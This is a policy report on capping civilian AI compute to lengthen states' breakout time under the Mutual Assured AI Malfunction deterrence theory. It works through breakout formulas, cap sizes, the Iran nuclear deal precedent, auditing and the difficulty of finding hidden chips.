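# Capping civilian AI compute to preserve warning time under deterrence

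## What is breakout, and why would anyone cap civilian compute to slow it?

In arms control, breakout is a state's rapid move from activity its rivals tolerate to building a weapon they would not accept. The word comes from nuclear diplomacy, where a country with a civilian uranium program already has much of what it needs for a bomb. Some writers on AI now use it for the worry that a state could turn over data centers that serve ordinary customers to a project to build an AI system powerful enough to dominate its rivals. Breakout time is how long the state would need to get from the decision to the finished system. Capping civilian compute, the AI chips and data centers that serve commercial and public users, is one way to lengthen that time.

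### Deterrence by sabotage

Longer breakout matters because of a theory of how great powers might restrain each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want to deter any state from seeking a "strategic monopoly", in which it alone holds AI capable enough to upset the nuclear balance and dictate terms to everyone else. Rivals would not threaten everyday AI services. A state seeking a monopoly endangers every other state if it loses control of its system, and still endangers its rivals if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and a government that understands this has a reason not to start.

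The threats escalate in steps. Spies find out what a rival is building. Hackers or bribed insiders then covertly sabotage the training, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's enrichment plant. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think attacking is easier than defending. They argue that no state can now defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long.

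MAIM differs most from its nuclear model in timing. Nuclear deterrence survives a late response because a submarine can retaliate after its home country has been hit. Sabotage of an AI project has to happen, in the words of Hendrycks and colleagues, "before it nears completion". Once training ends, the owner can copy the model to many places and may already be using it to build defenses or weapons that make retaliation useless. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes the same point about monitoring, that a regime gives no warning if it notices a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

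Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already in effect and needs no long treaty negotiation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that progress in hardware and algorithms will probably make any such regime temporary. The objection about belief is serious, but it is separate from the problem of time, because even a threat that everyone believes has to be carried out soon enough.

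### The central condition

Write *B* for breakout time, *D* for the time rivals take to detect the breakout, and *R* for their response time, which runs from detection to an effective countermeasure and includes confirming the finding and deciding what to do. The deterrence regime then needs

*B* > *D* + *R*.

The warning time is *B* − *D*, so the condition is that warning time must exceed response time. As a hypothetical example, if a state needs six months to break out, and its rivals need four months to notice and three to act, the rivals are a month too late. If breakout takes twelve months instead, they have five months to spare.

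*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around a similar inequality. Two AI powers agree to pause, but the one that is behind secretly continues. The leader stays ahead only if the time it takes to detect the cheating and restart its own program is shorter than the time the cheater needs to catch up, or if the pause ends first. Catching up is different from completing a decisive system, and the choice of threshold matters a good deal. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes a leader that doesn't respond during the pause. The leader then restarts on schedule and still reaches the model's final milestone, AI better than human scientists in every domain, before the follower does. Whether this counts as a successful breakout depends on whether the follower can use its temporary lead.

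Better inspection and espionage reduce *D*, though it is unclear how reliably. Sabotage prepared in advance reduces *R*. A cap on compute increases *B* because the state starts its dash with fewer chips, so it must either wait longer for the same computation or obtain more hardware first. The length of the added wait depends on the size of the computation and the speed of the available chips.

### Why the same chips can do either job

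AI chips are processors designed for the huge volumes of simple arithmetic that AI models require. Developers use them for training, which creates or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests or do tasks. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The number of FLOP measures the size of a computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware.

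Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used...* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 came to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running. Epoch AI calculates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that one million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

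Owners can move this capacity between uses. Gan treats serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research as competing uses of the same pool of chips. According to Epoch AI, for example, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, after giving research a larger share the year before. Capacity can also move between companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that its competitor xAI had built for itself.

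Even the boundary between training and inference is becoming less distinct. Muppidi, a reporter at The Information, quotes Peter Hoeschele, who runs the data center team for OpenAI's Stargate project, as saying "Let's stop talking about training versus inference". Hoeschele said OpenAI's models now ideally run, sample and train all the time. But large training runs still depend much more than most inference does on interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. A site built for customer traffic may therefore need new links before it can host a large training run. The time these changes take is conversion time, which is part of *B*.

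### The Iranian precedent

Arms controllers have previously lengthened a breakout time by capping equipment. In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its uranium enrichment. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran's civilian stock was mostly enriched to a few percent of that isotope and a bomb needs about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce both.

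The Iran deal's negotiators defined breakout as the time needed to accumulate the material for one bomb, not counting the time needed to build it. According to JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank, breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium a country has, how far it has enriched that uranium, how many centrifuges it can run, and how efficient they are. The deal limited all four. The figures below come from the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, US energy secretary Moniz's *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee* (2015), and the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*.

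| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | almost 12,000 kg | 300 kg |
| Enrichment level | up to 5%, with some at 20% | 3.67% |
| Installed centrifuges | nearly 20,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 enriching |
| Centrifuge type | advanced models in development | only the oldest model enriching |
| Breakout time | 2–3 months | 12 months or more |

The United States first chose a breakout time for Iran, then worked out the centrifuge limits needed to achieve it. A senior official quoted in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015) said that President Obama had set a one-year breakout time, lasting ten years, as the minimum requirement. In The Iran Primer's *Kerry Explains the Deal at CFR*, Secretary of State John Kerry said that a year left time for more sanctions, then ultimatums, then military force if necessary. JINSA judged that if breakout time fell below about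 two months, the United States and its partners might struggle to detect a dash for a bomb and respond effectively. The limits on declared plants did not address secret ones, so the deal also included inspections and surveillance that extended back to uranium ore and centrifuge manufacturing.

The longer breakout time lasted only while the limits held. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later expanded its program. By November 2024 its breakout time was a week or less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran then held an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The attackers argued that Iran was getting too close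 to a bomb, but the International Atomic Energy Agency had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. By October 2026 the United States and Iran were seven months into a war. Breakout time alone doesn't explain all this, but the case suggests that a very short breakout time can invite an attack even without evidence that anyone has decided to break out.

### Where the analogy weakens

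AI compute is spread throughout the economy, whereas Iran's centrifuges stood in two plants and few people outside the nuclear program depended on them. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, biology, robotics and many other uses. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. Ownership is far more concentrated than use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the total, which should make the chips easier to count, though no easier to give up.

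Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose a cap. They would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, but their purpose is to keep the chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and they urge the United States to manufacture more of its own. They want states to use inspections to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that consumer services are spared from sabotage. This works as long as the two remain different, but if a state can convert its consumer data centers in a few weeks, correctly finding them harmless today gives little assurance that they will be harmless next month.

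Unlike a centrifuge, AI can also speed up its own development. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. People in the industry take this prospect seriously. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

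This creates two problems for a cap. First, automated researchers run on inference, so a state could switch chips from serving customers to running thousands of these researchers within a day, without the fast interconnect that a large training run needs. Second, a cap limits only some of what determines breakout time. Two of JINSA's four factors describe machinery, and the other two describe enrichment work already done. Chips correspond to the machinery. Theucleus of existing models and methods is closest to the uranium stockpile, and a hardware limit doesn't reduce it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that breakout times may be very short even with limited compute if AI can automate AI research. States might then have to delete their strongest systems and return to weaker ones, which looks difficult to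 verify. Iran is a milder example. After it had gained experience with better centrifuges, US officials judged that returning to the deal's limits would no longer restore a full year of breakout time.

### Capping capacity and banning runs

A cap on capacity limits how much hardware a country, company or site may have, and is naturally measured in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents. This differs from a ban on certain training runs, which limits what anyone may do with the hardware and is naturally measured by the size of the run in FLOP.

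A ban by itself does little to lengthen breakout time, because all the chips are still there on the day a government decides to break it. In Gan's model, breakout time can even shrink while both sides keep to the pause, because compute keeps growing and a secret advance would succeed sooner with every month that passes. A ban on large runs also doesn't halt progress by those who obey it. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms keep improving models below the limit.

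Under a tight cap, a state that wants a larger cluster may have to build one. Finke cites about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, and twelve months for the fastest planned at gigawatt scale. If the state already has the chips, the cap adds roughly that much time to *B*, and construction is hard to hide. But if the cap comes with no rule about how compute is used, inspectors have no violation to look for until someone exceeds it, and a state could slowly and legally assemble a dangerous system while staying under it.

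Most proposals therefore combine limits on training runs with some control over chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose FLOP thresholds for training, verified by tracking AI chips. In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan analyzes, the United States and China declare their compute, let inspectors count the chips, and train only in audited clusters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the further possibility of dismantling data centers, chips or chip production. Daley considers a much looser bargain, in which each side may keep developing AI but announces large training runs in advance and accepts monitoring of them. That could shorten *D*, but *B* would still depend on the market for chips.

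## How is breakout time calculated, and what size of cap follows from it?

The negotiators of the Iran deal chose a breakout time and worked back to a number of centrifuges. Negotiators can set a cap on AI chips the same way. To do so, they need to estimate how much computation the prohibited project requires and how fast a state's civilian chips could do it.

### Building the formula

Suppose the project needs *F* FLOP in total. The state has *N* civilian chips and diverts a fraction *f* of them, so *f* × *N* chips work on the project. Each has a peak speed of *p* FLOP/s, but no large computation reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of peak speed they do achieve is the utilization, *u*. Together the diverted chips perform *f* × *N* × *p* × *u* operations per second, and dividing *F* by that rate gives the length of the computation. Conversion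 time, *C*, comes before it:

*B* = *C* + *F* / (*f* × *N* × *p* × *u*).

Now let *T* be the breakout time that the regime requires, which has to be longer than detection and response combined. The largest stock of chips that keeps *B* from falling below *T* is

*N*max = *F* / (*f* × *p* × *u* × (*T* − *C*)).

The cap rises in proportion to *F*, and it falls as chips get faster or the required time gets longer. If conversion alone takes as long as *T*, the regime needs no cap, because rivals have the time they need before the computation starts.

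Inspectors could use much the same arithmetic to check individual sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips do and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This requires the owner's cooperation, and a cap is meant to provide the only protection left if that ends, by ensuring that the owner has too few chips to finish such a run before rivals act.

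### A worked example

The following calculation is this report's own. It uses *p* = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and *u* = 0.4, and it assumes the worst case for the other two inputs, in which the state diverts every chip (*f* = 1) and needs no time for conversion (*C* = 0). One million H100-equivalents would then perform 4 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second, completing 10²⁷ FLOP in about 29 days and 10²⁸ FLOP in about 290 days.

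If the decisive system needs 10²⁸ FLOP and breakout must take at least 180 days, the cap is

10²⁸ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400) ≈ 1.6 million chips,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The 180 days are a placeholder. Requiring a full year would cut the cap to about 0.8 million, while 60 days of conversion time would raise it to 2.4 million.

The example's 10²⁸ FLOP is about 20 times the compute of the largest training run in Epoch AI's records, that of xAI's Grok 4, which used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a 20-fold increase takes a little under two years. The record is probably out of date, because Epoch AI has had limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, complains that the companies know how much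 compute each model took and could publish the figures at once.

The stock of chips is better known, and it is far above the cap. The table applies the example's assumptions to several holders. The ownership figures and the world total come from Epoch AI. The figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch's survey of chip users, and the figure for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, comes from Epoch's projections for the largest data centers.

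| Holder | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁷ FLOP | Days for 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, chips sold by end of 2025 | 20 million | 1.4 | 14 |
| Google, owned, end of 2025 | 5 million | 6 | 58 |
| Meta, owned, end of 2025 | 2.3 million | 13 | 126 |
| OpenAI, used, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 17 | 166 |
| *The example's cap* | *1.6 million* | *18* | *180* |
| Colossus 2, from July 2026 | 1.1 million | 26 | 263 |

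Google alone owned about three times as many chips as the example would allow a whole country. These numbers are old for such a fast-growing industry. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold a year. If the world stock of chips grew at that rate, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

The cap applies to each state separately, and states hold very different amounts of compute. Customs records summarized on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page suggest that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. By those shares, the United States has some 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁸ FLOP in 20 days. China has 2 million and would need about 145 days. To meet the cap, the United States would have to give up nearly nine-tenths of its chips and China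 about a fifth.

### How good are the inputs?

**The chip count, *N*,** is partly measurable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its 90 percent intervals span about a factor of two. Its estimates are pieced together from financial reports and press coverage, so inspectors with access to data centers should do better. Undeclared chips are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for worldwide. One government is unlikely to hold them all, but if a state at the example's cap did, its breakout time would drop from 180 days to about 111.

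It is also unclear which chips belong to which state. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the companies that own them, regardless of location, and American cloud companies often build abroad. A government can seize a data center on its own soil. It may also be able to order its own companies to turn over capacity in Malaysia or the Gulf, unless the host country cuts the power first. Counting by location and counting by ownership give different totals for China. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 1.12 million H100-equivalents under Chinese ownership, well below the 2 million estimated from customs shares. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. By the lower count, China was already under the example's cap at the end of 2025.

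**Peak speed, *p*,** is printed on the specification sheet, but it depends on the number format. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Epoch AI rates the H100 at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, about twice the speed in the example, which is closer to the 16-bit rate. Major AI developers now widely train in 8-bit formats, so the example's *p* is too low, which makes the cap too high. Developers can measure **utilization, *u*,** but outsiders have to guess it. In the cost estimates for their proposed agreement, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumed 50 percent utilization in 8-bit training. With that utilization and the H100's 8-bit speed, the formula gives a cap of about 650,000 chips instead of 1.6 million, well below the capacity of Colossus 2 alone.

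Peak speed also doesn't account for a chip's memory or its links to other chips, and inference depends heavily on both. Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A state could therefore stay under a cap counted in H100-equivalents and still considerably increase its capacity for a project that relies on inference by replacing old chips with newer ones.

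**The diverted fraction, *f*,** is up to the state that breaks out, so nobody can measure it beforehand. Setting it to 1 is safe but assumes that every commercial customer loses service on the first day. If the state had to leave half its chips with hospitals, banks and the army, the cap could double to 3.2 million.

Diverting a small fraction *f* of chips may be more dangerous without a cap. A tenth of the 14 million American chips would finish 10²⁸ FLOP in about 200 days, and customers might notice only higher prices and slower responses. Under a cap of 1.6 million, a state would have to divert every chip to finish in 180 days, which is much harder to hide. So a cap might shorten detection time as well as lengthen breakout time, an advantage that the formula for *B* doesn't include.

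The formula also assumes that the diverted chips can work together. Epoch AI cautions that a large data center may not operate as a single training cluster. Developers have linked several campuses into one cluster, but rarely, and only below frontier scale. If long-distance training stayed impractical, *N* would count only the chips at the largest site, and a state could safely keep many medium-sized sites. Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on that limitation. They expect a government that breaks an agreement to deliberately spread its training run across many sites, and they worry about sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Limiting the size of each site without limiting the total would then do little to lengthen breakout time.

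### The size of the project

The estimate of the project's total computation, *F*, could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, compared with two or three for the other inputs. Because the cap is proportional to *F*, any error in *F* changes the cap by the same factor.

Nobody has measured how much computation a strategically decisive system takes, because nobody has built one. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training becomes particularly dangerous, so they propose a low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, and neither has given its owner any power to dictate terms to other countries. Koopmanschap and Barten collected four proposals for a firm ceiling on training runs, and the ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. These are policy limits with a safety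 margin, so they are better used as low guesses at *F* than as central estimates.

The next table keeps the example's other assumptions and changes only *F*.

| *F* (FLOP) | For comparison | Time on one million chips | Cap for 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Lowest proposed ceiling | 42 minutes | 160 |
| 10²⁵ | Twice gpt-oss-120B | 7 hours | 1,600 |
| 10²⁶ | A fifth of Grok 4 | 3 days | 16,000 |
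| 10²⁷ | Twice Grok 4; highest proposed ceiling | 29 days | 160,000 |
| 10²⁸ | 20 times Grok 4 | 290 days | 1.6 million |
| 10²⁹ | 200 times Grok 4 | 8 years | 16 million |

If governments set the cap at 1.6 million chips and the true requirement is 10²⁷ FLOP, a state could break out in 18 days, and its rivals would not get the warning they were relying on. If the true requirement is 10²⁹ FLOP, breakout would take almost five years, and countries would have given up most of their AI industry for protection they didn't need. A cap of 16 million chips would have roughly equaled the world's entire running stock at the end of 2025.

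Combining the errors widens the range further. With *F* at 10²⁷, 8-bit speeds and 50 percent utilization, the cap is about 65,000 chips, roughly what Alibaba's Zhangbei data center had in late 2025. With *F* at 10²⁹, the example's slower chips, half of them diverted and 60 days of conversion, the cap is 48 million chips. Governments would have to agree on *F* before choosing a cap in this range, and *F* will probably fall as methods improve.

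### Why a real project could take longer

So far *F* has stood for one successful training run, but developers use much of their compute for other things. According to media reports summarized in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments and the rest for final training runs and customer traffic. Other AI companies also use more compute for experiments than for final runs, according to Epoch AI. If a breakout project had to repeat that research, it would need more than twice the compute of the final run, and 180 days would become more than a year.

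Synthetic data and failed runs also add to the total. Developers increasingly train models on material that other models have generated, and generating it takes inference compute that a count of training FLOP leaves out. If a 180-day run failed halfway and had to start again from the beginning, it would take 270 days.

Some delays do not shrink however many chips a state has. Researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and a model's training steps have to run in order. The formula leaves out these delays, so doubling the chips always halves the time. A simple correction is to add a fixed period for work that can't run in parallel, which has the same effect as conversion time. Adding ninety days would double the example's cap to 3.2 million.

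A regime probably shouldn't rely very far on these delays. Unless the agreement also restricts research, a state can run many of the experiments and generate much of the data before it breaks out, labeling the work ordinary commercial research. A project may also be lucky and have no failed runs. The fixed period depends on how fast researchers work, and AI systems are already changing that speed.

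### Why it could take less time

A state that breaks out can continue training an existing model (post-training) rather than start from scratch, just as Iran could start from uranium it had already enriched. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, a tenth of their limit for a new model. The ratio is a judgment about risk, and nobody has measured it. But if an existing model did save nine-tenths of the work, the 10²⁸ FLOP project would need only 10²⁷ more. The state with 1.6 million chips would finish in 18 days, and the cap would have to be 160,000 chips to restore the breakout time to 180 days.

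The time saved depends on how close the permitted models already are to the goal. Grok 4's training run used only 5 percent of 10²⁸ FLOP, so if progress depended only on accumulated computation, starting from such a model would save about nine days out of 180. The danger is that a fairly small amount of further training could turn a useful commercial model into something much more capable. In that case, *F* should be the computation still needed to reach the goal from the best model a state holds on the day it breaks out. To estimate that, inspectors would need to know which models exist and how capable they are. A ceiling on permitted training runs would keep the starting point further from the goal.

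## How much warning time do detection and response need?

The 180 days of breakout time in the worked example were a placeholder. Replacing that figure requires adding up the time rivals need for each step between the start of a breakout and an effective countermeasure. They have to notice a sign, confirm that it indicates a breakout, decide what to do, and act. The detection time *D* covers the first step, and the response time *R* covers the other three.

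Published estimates cover very little of the time that detection and response would need. Two researchers have proposed a reporting system that could reveal some breakouts within a few weeks if data center owners cooperate. Nobody seems to have estimated how many days or weeks rivals would need to confirm a breakout, decide how to respond, or act against the AI project. If the project runs on undeclared chips, rivals might not notice it at all.

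### Noticing a change at a declared site

A data center looks much the same from above whether it serves customers or trains a forbidden model, because the building, chips and cooling equipment don't change. Rivals therefore need inside information from usage records, inspectors, whistleblowers or spies.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) makes the most specific proposal, a system for checking whether AI companies are slowing down. Dean and Larsen both also worked on Plan A. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safety work and research that makes models more capable. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

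A diversion of chips would then show up clearly after about two weeks, plus the time the company and the auditor need to prepare the report. Two to four weeks is a reasonable guess for *D*. That is quick for arms control, but under the worked example's assumptions, one million H100-equivalents would perform almost 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks, about as much as it took to train Grok 4.

The size of the diversion matters too. In an illustration by Dean and Larsen, a company that has agreed to slow down spends 20 percent of its compute on making models more capable, compared with 66 percent for a company that hasn't. An auditor would almost certainly notice a jump from 20 to 66 percent. Smaller shifts could be hidden by errors in the auditor's estimates. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit those errors to about 6 percent, even if companies try hard to mislead the auditor.

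If a whole country could hide 6 percent of its chips this way, the United States, with some 14 million H100-equivalents, could hide 840,000, enough to complete 10²⁸ FLOP in a little under a year. Under the example's cap of 1.6 million, it could hide 96,000, which would need more than eight years. A cap therefore makes imperfect auditing much safer, and this is perhaps a better argument for a cap than the extra months it adds to an open dash.

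All of this assumes honest records. Dean and Larsen want to attach legal liability to false reports, but liability would do little to prevent them if the government itself is behind the diversion. It could order its companies to stop reporting, which would alert rivals within two weeks, or to report falsely, which might not. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Reported totals may also be too coarse. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an overview of verification methods, argues that the split between training and inference reveals little about whether a state is complying, and that inspectors need evidence about individual jobs. For example, automated researchers and customer services both run on inference, so the totals would not distinguish them.

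Monitoring devices inside data centers could supply such evidence, but they are still one to two years from ready, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario. Without cooperation or such devices, *D* depends on spies and leaks, and there is no public estimate of how quickly they would reveal a change of use.

### Finding undeclared chips

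A covert project runs on chips that a state never declared or has diverted from declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten divide policing an agreement into three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, ensuring that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that finding undeclared chips is the first of these tasks to become impossible as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

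They reason that inspectors who know where a chip is can watch it, whatever the size of the forbidden project, and can switch off the power as a last resort. New chips come from so few factories that governments could halt production if tracking failed. But a smaller hidden site gives off weaker signals, and there are more ordinary buildings it could be mistaken for.

Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. A site of about 1 megawatt can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one of about 100 kilowatts fits in a 12-meter container. Analysts can't identify even a 10-megawatt data center from electricity records alone, because its steady demand resembles that of a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency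 mine.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open-source test, in which a classifier found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but the test did not involve anyone trying to hide. They think that if a state conceals a site, even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice, although the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

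Public sources have so far placed only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents in identified facilities. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites when it compiled the list of facilities. Many of the other chips have a known owner but no published address, and inspectors could ask the owner where they are. The million or so chips with no traceable owner are more worrying.

Smugglers have gotten large numbers of chips past American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. Many of these chips may be serving ordinary customers rather than sitting in secret military sites, and China could declare them if it joined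 an agreement. But American inspectors who relied on sales records would not know how many chips to expect.

### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, is more optimistic. In its *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029, and inspectors then search for existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of them. Most chips sit in data centers too big to hide, and customer records from chip designers and factories would lead inspectors to most of the others. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, write that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare.

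That leaves about 1.5 percent hidden, but it is not entirely clear what total this refers to, because Astral Codex Ten applies the figure both to all existing chips and to China's chips alone. At the end of 2025, 1.5 percent of all chips would have been 300,000 H100-equivalents, and 1.5 percent of China's would have been about 30,000. Estimates of 1.5 percent and 0.5 percent can also agree if they use different denominators. A country that owns a third of the world's chips and hides 1.5 percent of its own is hiding 0.5 percent of the world's.

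Breakout time depends more on the number of hidden chips than on their percentage of the world total. The table below applies the worked example's assumptions to several possible hidden stocks, using the world total at the end of 2025.

| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Time for 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site at the satellite limit | 10,000 | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1.5% of China's chips | 30,000 | 2.6 years | 26 years |
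| 0.5% of the world's chips | 100,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 300,000 | 3 months | 2.6 years |
| Median estimate of chips smuggled to China | 660,000 | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| Chips with no traceable owner | 1 million | 4 weeks | 10 months |

A single site small enough to avoid detection by satellite poses little danger if the decisive system needs 10²⁷ FLOP or more. But many such sites could be dangerous if the state can run them as a single system.

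Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project thinks a covert project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate fits the 30,000 chips in the table. It fits 300,000 chips only if the project needs about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP or runs into delays that more chips can't shorten. If the world's stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year until the end of 2028, 1.5 percent of it would be about 5 million H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in under two months. The estimate should probably not be applied to other agreements without checking its assumptions.

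Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of how much compute it has, as well as the inspectors and their equipment. If the declared total is too low, finding 98.5 percent of it gives little information about the chips left out.

Plan A also protects against covert projects by letting the open ones keep advancing. Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with them. A tight cap weakens this protection. A hidden stock of 300,000 chips is about 2 percent of what the United States has now, but it would be 19 percent of the 1.6 million allowed in the worked example. Reducing the civilian stock therefore slows an open dash but makes a rival's hidden chips more valuable.

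None of these figures measures how long a search would take. Suppose rivals have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a covert project that runs on a million hidden chips and needs ten months to finish. They have a 65 percent chance of finding it before it finishes. But if their response takes six months, they have to find it in the first four, and their chance falls to 34 percent. The same cap applied to *hidden* chips would slow the project and give rivals many more months to look. A cap on civilian chips doesn't limit hidden ones unless it comes with better control of the chip supply.

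### Confirming what the sign means

If analysts notice that a rival has moved half a million chips from serving customers to research, they still have to judge whether this is a bid for dominance or a company preparing its next product. No published estimate exists of how long that takes, and some critics doubt that anyone could make this judgment reliably.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that compute, chips and data centers are poor signs of how close a state is to superintelligence, because new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from data can matter just as much. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025 that needed much less infrastructure than the leading American models of the time. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them, even though DeepSeek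 was a company working in the open.

False alarms and missed advances could both be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage it. American spies might also miss a new architecture, leaving the United States to respond too late. AI Frontiers adds that research is spread across many laboratories, that states would release false information about their progress, and that spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods. A government that expects an attack might decide to strike first.

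The argument is strong against a regime that uses compute to *forecast* a rival's progress, but weaker against a cap, because inspectors enforcing a cap only have to count chips, not know how close anyone is to superintelligence. However, a cap assumes that nobody can build the decisive system without a lot of compute, and DeepSeek-R1 is some evidence against that. A more efficient method would reduce *F*, so rivals could know the exact number of chips and still be wrong about how much time they have.

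MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, approaches the problem through the theory of deterrence. It lists seven conditions that a workable threat has to meet:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Rivals can monitor the red line.
3. Rivals can communicate clearly where it is.
4. They can credibly carry out the threat.
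5. They are credibly willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the state would gain.
7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

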